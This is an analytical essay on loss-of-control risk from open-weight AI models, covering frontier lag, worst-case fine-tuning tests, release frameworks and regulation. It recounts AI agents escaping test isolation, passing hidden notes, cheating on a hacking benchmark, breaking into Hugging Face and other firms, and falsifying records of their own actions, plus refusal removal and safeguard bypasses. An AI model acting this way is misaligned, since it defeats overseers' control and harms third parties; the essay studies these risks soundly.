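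The two sides disagree partly about which mistake is worse. Wrongly withholding a model delays its benefits, but wrongly releasing one can't be undone. This favours caution when a model may have a new and dangerous capability. It gives much less reason to withhold a model that is weaker than several already available, because those stronger models can't be recalled. Casper and colleagues, who work on making open-weight models safer, consider it unclear how much risk such models add compared with closed ones. Present evidence supports that view better than it supports the claim that they add no risk or the claim that they add a great deal.

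### Benefits that belong in the calculation

Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits. Many of those benefits, such as keeping medical records private and supporting small languages better, may justify a release but have no bearing on loss of control. A net figure for loss of control can include only benefits that change the chance of losing control or regaining it.

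Safety research is the clearest example. Researchers with access to the weights found that models trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge can still have it, which a tester who can only ask questions would miss. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples can bring the knowledge back. Those examples could not have taught the model the missing facts, so the unlearning must have hidden the knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues report that editing particular directions in the model's internal activity also broke leading unlearning methods.

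This result matters for closed models too. A developer who relied on unlearning to argue that a model lacked a dangerous ability would be wrong, and might not find out by asking the model questions. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests show a model's worst behaviour is at least as bad as what the testers saw, while tests that tamper with the weights give a better idea of how bad it could get. A customer could run some of these tests through a fine-tuning service, but editing the model's internal activity requires the weights.

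In the example, the release raised the risk from 0.0225 to 0.025. Research that depended on the release would cancel the increase if it made all the modified copies 10% less risky. It is reasonable to hope for that much from a good safety result, although reckless operators are the least likely to apply one.

The benefits of a release should also be compared with what existing open models already offer. If 90% of operators could have used an existing open model, most researchers probably could have too, and the discovery about unlearning did not require the newest one. A release adds most to research when the model does something that earlier open models don't. For instance, emergent misalignment appeared more consistently in the largest open-weight models than in small ones, so researchers who had only small models might have underestimated it. The models most useful for studying loss of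 control may therefore also add most to the risk.

Tse and colleagues say that developers can keep many of the advantages of openness without publishing the weights, by giving vetted researchers access. But the developer then decides who studies the model and for how long. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from repeating earlier experiments, and that built-in safety measures can make some studies impossible. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw them from researchers or from reckless operators.

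A related benefit is that more outsiders can look for flaws in an open model. But they can't tell from the weights alone what was in the training data, so they may not know whether a model did well on a test because it was trained on the questions. Malicious users can study the weights too, and Bengio and colleagues note that these users may be able to find weaknesses that also exist in similar closed models.

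The effect of open models on concentration of power is harder to weigh. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models prevent a few companies from deciding alone how AI systems may behave. They also expect open models to reduce dependence on any single model. They compare such dependence to the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which put many computers at risk because so many used the same makers' processors. If people use many different models, one flaw affects fewer systems, but there are more separate flaws to find and repair.

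It is also uncertain how far open weights spread power. According to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, they are likely to increase competition among companies that build products on AI models, but their effect on competition among model developers is unclear. If a company gives its weights away, its model may become an industry standard, and the company could then use other people's improvements for free. A few open models could come to dominate, leaving most of the products built on them with the same flaws.

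## Whether closed laboratories are the greater source of danger

Many researchers who study loss of control worry mainly about the companies that build the most capable AI models, because those models should be the first to show a dangerous ability. A company that finds such an ability can warn the world, which then has time to prepare and to stop others from publishing similar models. If a weaker open-weight model escapes control anyway, people can use stronger models that they still control to defend against it.

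The LessWrong essay on loss of control in open models, posted in early 2025, challenged the view that closed laboratories are the greater source of danger. Its author had talked to several leading researchers in August 2024 and found most of them much less concerned about open models than about laboratories. A few conversations can't show how common this view is, but danielms uses similar reasoning to argue that open-weight models are not the immediate problem.

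### Four objections and some replies

The essay makes four objections:

1. Laboratories may not report what they find. They had become more secretive and more focused on profit. Even Anthropic's safety policy, probably the strongest at the time, promised only summaries of tests on released models and nothing about models in development.
2. Nobody has agreed on what counts as a serious warning. In experiments in 2024, leading models schemed against their developers and tampered with their own rewards, but researchers disagreed about how worrying this was.
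3. Other companies may go on publishing models after a warning. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all favoured open releases, and a single company is enough to put a capable model in everyone's hands.
4. Governments have not committed to stepping in. A Californian bill, SB 1047, contained fairly modest rules for open models and still met strong opposition from the industry. To work, restrictions would also have to apply worldwide.

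In the comments, a researcher who develops safety techniques replied that the world is better off if the most powerful developers keep control of their models, even while others run misaligned models without safeguards. Controlled models can help defend against attacks from uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources and in research.

Another commenter pointed out that published weights don't come with the computing power to run them. Generating instructions for making a weapon takes very little computing power, so open weights could greatly help a small group that wants to make one. They help less with running thousands of agents. A third commenter proposed that companies stop publishing weights before models can copy themselves and adapt without help. The reply was that this limit might come too late, because a published model can gain abilities long after release.

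Even so, laboratories may stay silent and governments may be slow. The reply about defence holds only if the strongest models are well ahead of open-weight ones and under reliable control. By late 2026 there was evidence on both points.

### How far open-weight models trail

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight one, then count the time between their releases. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on a general index that combines many tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on November 4, and a month later it still led all open-weight models.

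Hacking ability is more relevant to loss of control than general ability, because an agent may need it to get past restrictions or enter other machines. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's American assessment of the same model gave similar figures.

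| Source and subject | Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, general | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |

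Some of the differences come from the choice of test. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97% on an advanced high school mathematics test, which was too easy to separate them. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on the private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests and by 4 to 6 months on public ones, which developers can train for, deliberately or not.

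The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on December 3. Its weights came out about 100 days after those of K3, so if no other open-weight model had overtaken K3 in the meantime, the lag would have reached about 195 days before dropping to 64. A figure taken on release day therefore understates the usual gap.

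Analysts also disagree about what counts as catching up. Raschka requires an equal or higher score, while the research firm SemiAnalysis counts DeepSeek V3 as having matched GPT-4o, even though DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5.

The lag can vary a lot by subject. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the leading models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI gave each model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading American models gained the most serious kind of control over the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The agencies did not state the lag in months, and their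 estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the uneven result. An American official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those answers would learn little about hacking. If this is correct, filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones. The delay may be short, though, since K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test.

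All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that are on sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The private models matter most for loss of control, because a new danger should appear in them first.

### What a few months are worth

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Suppose a laboratory finds that a new model can break into well-protected networks, and keeps the model private for three months before releasing it. If open-weight models match it four months after release, defenders have seven months to prepare. But they can use that time only if the laboratory tells them what it found.

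A seven-month lag is long enough to fix many software flaws and train staff. It gives countries very little time to negotiate common rules, and the LessWrong essay called even a lag of just under a year unrealistically short for that. The lag only delays the danger. If a model needs a certain level of ability to escape control, open-weight models will reach that level later unless their progress stops or companies stop publishing them.

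A weaker model can also exploit work that stronger ones have already done. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. In an October 2026 experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 used such fixes to work out attacks on the old version, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender with a better model may find a flaw first, but publishing the fix can show a weaker model where to look. Getting the update to users quickly is then more useful than being months ahead at finding flaws.

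The price of running a model also affects how widely it spreads. A full run of UK AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI left their test environment and broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. This is the best-documented case of a laboratory's models acting outside its control, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account.

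The incident began in May, when OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the training environments had no internet access, and agents in them were not supposed to communicate with each other. The agents found ways to reach the internet and leave each other notes through an internal service that supplied software.

An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the service, and it failed. When the security team rebuilt it, they happened to erase the message board, which the people leading the response did not know about. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests.

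One of these tests, ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some tasks were impossible. On July 8, agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board and began looking for ways to cheat. They got back onto the internet, and on July 9 they took over part of an application at another cloud company, Modal. The next day they found Hugging Face login details that users had accidentally made public.

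The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 and spread to several groups of servers by the following day. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster on July 19. A security alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

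Hugging Face had been investigating an attack without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes the attacker as an autonomous agent system and says the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. The intruders had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets it hosts.

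OpenAI and Hugging Face first gave different accounts of the attack. OpenAI described stolen login details and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face traced the entry to a malicious dataset, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's August timeline includes both accounts, so each company had probably described a different part of the same attack.

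About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the investigation led by METR. No person had told them to. OpenAI first said that their goal was to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that it was mainly to find out how the test was scored. Most had already obtained the right data by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scoring system to also check how they had obtained it, so the attack gained them nothing.

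Some agents left the board after noting in their reasoning that the attack was wrong, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others had doubts but carried on after another agent posted permission. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". None of this suggests a plan to seize power, but agents with a narrow aim still took over machines at several companies.

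METR also found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which overseers rely on to notice when a model misbehaves. About 7% of the transcripts it checked contained falsified passages, all of them small. However, METR did not examine the warning signs in May and June or OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report.

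This was not a full loss of control by the definition used for running systems, because the agents depended on a model running on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. However, it did not know for most of July. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that current models could cause a loss of control.

### The safeguards missing from the test

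OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it tested them without many of the protections its customers' copies have.

| Safeguard | During the test |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse hacking requests | Reduced |
| Filters that block high-risk hacking | Switched off |
| ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software | Not used |
| Automatic review of the agents' actions | Not used |
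| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not running |
| Isolation from the internet and other agents | In place, but the agents got around it |

These protections would have made a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's standard set-up could make these attacks more than 100 times rarer. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

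The agents were therefore running under much the same conditions as an open-weight model whose operator has removed its refusals and doesn't watch it. Although the incident happened inside a closed laboratory, it also supports the argument about open weights, because it shows that leaving out ordinary safeguards can greatly change what a capable agent does, even when nobody asks it to cause harm. In the invented example, modified copies were only five times as likely as ordinary ones to pursue a course nobody intended. The real factor of 100 would make them far riskier, though it comes from one unusually tempting test.

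OpenAI could switch the protections back on for every later test, and it now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models at this level with tools. When an alert is among the most serious, staff have to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Operators of downloaded models can adopt the same rules, but nobody can require them to.

### Did the warning work?

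The incident tests the idea that laboratories will encounter the danger first and warn everyone else. Laboratories did encounter it first, and OpenAI published a detailed account, named its own mistakes and let outside researchers read more than a thousand transcripts. That is a better response than the LessWrong essay led its readers to expect.

But the public heard about the intrusion from the victim, five days before OpenAI identified itself. OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May, and the company told nobody outside until August. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the testing either. No one seems to have hidden these signs. Different teams saw different parts, and the company had no clear rule for when to stop. This fits the essay's second objection better than its first.

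The law may not require such a warning. The Next Web reports that European reporting rules may not cover an internal model like the one that did most of the damage. In the United States, two members of Congress cited the intrusion when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report certain serious events, but only those outside structured testing. It might not cover an intrusion like this one, which began in a structured test.

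Companies kept publishing open-weight models as well. K3's weights were due by July 27, less than a week after OpenAI's announcement, and Amazon published Ergo in December. Moonshot removed attack material from K3.1 Pro, so a warning can change how a company releases a model without stopping the release. Meta, which the essay described as firmly committed to open models, offered its Muse Spark model only through an API in April, before the incident, according to Epoch AI's data.

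### Defence with the weaker model

Hugging Face used AI to defend itself. An automated system had detected the first signs of the attack, and the company then wanted a language model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading closed models through their developers' services. The services' filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's.

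The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, without any stolen login details leaving the company. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that was several months behind the leading closed models, but it helped defend against stronger closed models.

This is nearly the opposite of what the laboratory-centred view predicts. The strongest models were out of control, and the defenders could not use the strong models that were still under control. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, says this is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face was more restrained, saying that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready.

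Part of the problem is access, which developers can fix. OpenAI soon admitted Hugging Face to a programme that places fewer restrictions on trusted defenders. Reading a log is also easier than stopping an attack in progress, and a stronger model might matter more for the latter. But a small company that has never dealt with OpenAI won't be in such a programme when it needs one. An open-weight model may be the only defence available to that company, and estimates of marginal risk should include this benefit.

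### Other incidents, and ones that might stay hidden

Other laboratories soon reported similar events. By September, a review that Anthropic began after OpenAI's announcement had found four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

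These cases show that leading models can get past their developers' restrictions. They also show that a developer can find out what happened and stop it, though often late and sometimes only because another company spoke up first.

In August, the open-weight model Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, a smaller event of the same kind. Agents run by a private operator could soon attempt more. K3.1 Pro, which anyone can now download, matches the general score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released around September 1. No public model before Fable 5.1 had scored as high, so by this measure K3.1 Pro is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the intrusion. The other, an unreleased research model, carried out most of the intrusion, and K3.1 Pro may be weaker at hacking than its general score suggests.

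The cost of running many agents is still an obstacle. If each running copy of K3.1 Pro could serve ten agents, 700 agents would need 70 copies. At the earlier estimate of $60 to $96 an hour for each copy of K3, running them for two and a half days would cost about $250,000 to $400,000. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could. A few agents would cost much less and might still do serious damage.

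Hugging Face would probably have noticed such an attack, because it detected this one without OpenAI's help. But it would have had much more trouble finding out what was behind the attack. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. A private operator whose agents had done this without being told to would have good reason to delete the records and say nothing. The police would then have an unsolved hacking case, and nobody but the operator would know that an AI system had acted against its operator's intentions.

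## How developers and governments assess a release

The most useful checks on an open-weight model come before its release, because outsiders can't see what happens on a private operator's machines. The developer therefore has to assess copies that don't exist yet, some of which will belong to people it would have refused as customers.

### Retraining a model for harm

In worst-case testing, a developer retrains its own model to be as dangerous as possible, measures what that version can do, and uses the result to decide whether to publish the weights. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can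 do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the tests. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least $1 million to spend on computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then did what such an attacker might do:

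1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and its scores on general science questions held up.
2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about finding errors in laboratory procedures.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, with a browser and a command line.

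They compared the results with those from three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and from o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below "High".

On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. A developer who tested only the released model would have missed this capability. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

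Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention by making them against a live system.

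OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small but warned that their measurements were noisy. They had not retrained the rival open-weight models, so those models looked weaker than they could be, and the comparison probably overstates how much risk gpt-oss added. But their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

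### What the gpt-oss study left out

The study did not test for loss of control. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement, the category in OpenAI's safety policy closest to loss of control, because they considered gpt-oss far from "High" capability in that category and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

In the hacking tests, gpt-oss failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than for reasons specific to security. An agent with these weaknesses would also have trouble keeping itself running against people's wishes. The results are therefore indirect evidence that gpt-oss was unable to escape control in 2025, at least with the tools available then.

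OpenAI's gpt-oss study doesn't show how retraining might change the model's inclinations, because OpenAI trained it to be more obedient to people with bad aims, not to deceive its operator or avoid shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute's later experiments with reward hacking in gpt-oss models came closer to testing this. OpenAI's study also didn't vary the agent's permissions. The agent worked in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, with a browser that blocked websites containing the answers.

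Wallace and colleagues described their attacker, but Zhang argues that developers routinely leave such assumptions about the attacker vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would help with assessing misuse. To assess loss of control, developers would also have to specify what the operator lets the agent do and how closely anyone watches it, because a careless operator with little skill or money can still give the agent access to a cloud account.

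Comparison with other open models has also become a weaker test since 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates Beam's hacking risk as "Limited" because its abilities are similar to those of comparable open-weight models. Beam does better than every Western open model but worse than the leading open models. In August 2025, the description "no better than existing open models" applied to a model that failed in every simulated network, but by late 2026 it could apply to one that completes some long attacks by itself. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

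### Setting a lower threshold for open models

Tse and colleagues offer a more general method. A developer judges a release on four dimensions:

- Enabling capability is what the model can do. For an open-weight model, this means what a well-resourced person could get out of it after further training, whereas a closed developer can assess the system it actually runs.
- Deployment environment is where and how people will run the model, including the oversight available there.
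- Threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model's own misalignment.
- Societal resilience is how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when its risk exceeds that amount.

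An open model should cross the risk threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The developer of a closed model can reduce some of the risk by monitoring use and banning accounts, but an open model reaches every kind of user at once. Tse and colleagues divide these users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer.

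The formula for *p* gives an idea of how much stricter the threshold might have to be. In the invented example, *b* and *c* were each 0.01 for the closed model, and 0.1 and 0.5 for a modified copy. Their product is 500 times as high for the copy, so to keep the risk of each deployment the same, the copy would have to be 500 times less likely to pursue a course nobody intended. Few developers could demonstrate that, so in practice most would have to show that the model is too weak to escape.

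The result places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk is acceptable even for copies that people have retrained to cause harm. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers or running the model as a service while it continues testing. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

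### One agent, two verdicts

Suppose a developer has built a coding agent that runs on a single graphics card. It works for hours without help and is good at administering servers. When the developer asks it to install a working copy of itself on another machine, it fails in all ten attempts. With further training and better tools, it succeeds in three out of ten.

| Dimension | As a closed service | With published weights |
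|---|---|---|
| Enabling capability | 0 successes in 10 | 3 successes in 10, perhaps more as methods improve |
| Deployment environment | The developer's servers, with monitoring | Anything from a laptop to a company's cloud account, sometimes unattended |
| Threat source | Customers, and the model's own faults | Anyone with a graphics card, and faults that later training introduces |
| Societal resilience | The developer can stop every copy | Cloud companies can't see copies in homes and offices |

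The closed service would probably be in the green zone, but the open release of the same model would be at least yellow. It would be red if the developer treats unaided copying as a red line.

The model's size could also change the answer. If each copy needed 24 high-end processors, as in the earlier estimate for Kimi K3, cloud companies would have a good chance of finding runaway copies, and the developer could reasonably choose yellow rather than red.

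Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. This lets a developer account for such differences, but two careful developers could still put the same agent in different zones, and an outside reviewer would have trouble proving either wrong. Each developer also has a commercial reason to prefer the more lenient zone.

The yellow zone is also harder to use for open models. A closed developer can manage a moderate risk by checking customers' identities and filtering requests, and can tighten these measures later. For an open-weight model, every yellow-zone option means withholding the weights for some time or from some people. If tests during that time can't change the final decision, the delay gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make the released model less dangerous.

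The thresholds, including the red lines for loss of control, come from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which also sets yellow lines as early warnings. Under the newer framework, crossing any of these red lines is a reason to suspend a release. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for related dangers, including strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. However, many measures in the earlier framework depend on the developer still controlling the model.

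Under the newer framework, developers should test copies of a model modified by fine-tuning, direct editing of the weights, merging with other models and several other kinds of tampering. They should also retest when they change a model's tools or its ability to act as an agent. The framework treats permissions as part of the deployment environment but contains no procedure for testing an agent under broad permissions.

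Another part of the framework is poorly suited to loss of control. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and apply lighter measures to open models well below that level. This makes sense for judging how much a release adds to existing risk. But whether an agent can escape depends on its own abilities and the defences it meets, and the existence of a better closed model doesn't in itself make an open one easier to contain. Better closed models could strengthen those defences, but only for people who have access to them.

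### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, trained the model specifically to find security flaws and announced it on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

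ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists outside participants in the trials, including researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including old ones in Android, Windows and macOS.

These results show how the model can help people repair software and how it could help attackers. They don't show how a retrained copy behaves or what an unsupervised agent does with the model. Tse and colleagues say that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they don't describe those evaluations.

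A two-week delay would have ended on August 28. The weights were presumably public by September 17, when CAISI, the US government's testing body, assessed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, reported on September 29 that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but the claim is specific and anyone with the weights can check it. Stronger refusals would have held off casual users for longer, but would have made less difference to anyone able to retrain the model.

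Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than twice its predecessor's score, on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real software flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment on October 30 and also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The result most relevant to loss of control came from the security company Irregular. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, more than any other open model Irregular had tested. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Ignoring instructions falls well short of resisting shutdown, and agents built on closed models do it too, but an assessment for loss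 of control should find this kind of fault before release. The report appeared in late October, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

The delay still had some value because it gave software makers two weeks in which only Z.ai and its partners could use the model to look for flaws. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But two weeks is a short time to fix more than 2,000 flaws and get the updates to users, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it was published.

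### SaferAI and CAISI on GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a non-profit, had already assessed GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, for four risks, including loss of control, but news coverage focused on hacking and biology. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2. The model refused most of the 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose, such as sabotage, but none of the ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without openly malicious framing. SaferAI's tasks may have resembled the second group, which would explain why its results seem to differ from CAISI's. If so, the two assessments support the same conclusion, that GLM-5.2 recognises a malicious request when the purpose is stated but will do much of the same work when it isn't.

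This matters for loss of control because an agent rarely receives an instruction that mentions a malicious purpose. An operator may ask it to test a network or keep a service running, and breaking into another machine may then look like an ordinary technical step. Even an unmodified copy of GLM-5.2 would probably not refuse to take that step. But neither result shows how likely the model is to take it without being asked.

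### European, Chinese and American rules

The European Union has the most explicit rule. Its Code of Practice treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside hacking, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. Tse and colleagues explain that developers of such models still have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Developers of leading open-weight models are therefore excused from few of the duties that matter most for loss of control.

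The Code also lists sources of risk for developers to consider, including a model's access to tools, the level of human oversight, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. This list covers both permissions and modified copies, but the quality of the assessment depends largely on how each developer chooses to test them.

People who modify a model will usually not have these duties. They become responsible as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold for such changes of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. So someone who makes a safe model dangerous may have no duty to test it, and the original developer has to anticipate what that person will do.

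The available evidence on loss of control also covers less than the Code's definition does. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers on the Code's four risks. For loss of control, it uses multiple-choice questions about whether a model wants power, resources or survival, and whether it would side with other AI systems against the people running it. Across all four risks, Anthropic comes first with 73.5 points and Mistral last with 17.9. Z.ai, which publishes its weights, scores 59.3 to Google's 50.9, so publishing weights does not by itself lead to a poor grade. But a model's answers about power are weak evidence of what it would do with a cloud account. Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave in some tests while leaving its answers in ordinary tests unchanged.

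In China, the national standards committee TC260 has issued guidance on open models. According to Tse and colleagues, the guidance is that developers and open-source communities should agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. All of these measures depend on the cooperation of whoever downloads the model. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher cited by The Next Web, thinks China's binding rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

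The United States mostly tests open models after their release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers general ability, hacking, resistance to agent hijacking, and refusals, but has no section on loss of control. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so it could have tested a version without refusals, but it didn't. It acknowledges that its results are therefore only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Its counterpart, UK AISI, has concentrated on hacking when comparing open models with closed ones.

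A separate, voluntary White House programme reviews some closed models for hacking risks. According to The Next Web, it reportedly does not yet include open models. Early review would be most useful for open models, because a government that finds a problem in a closed model after release can still ask the developer to restrict it. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

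### Modified copies with broad permissions

The assessments differ in how far they look beyond the model as its developer released it.

| Assessment | Loss of control | Modified copies | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
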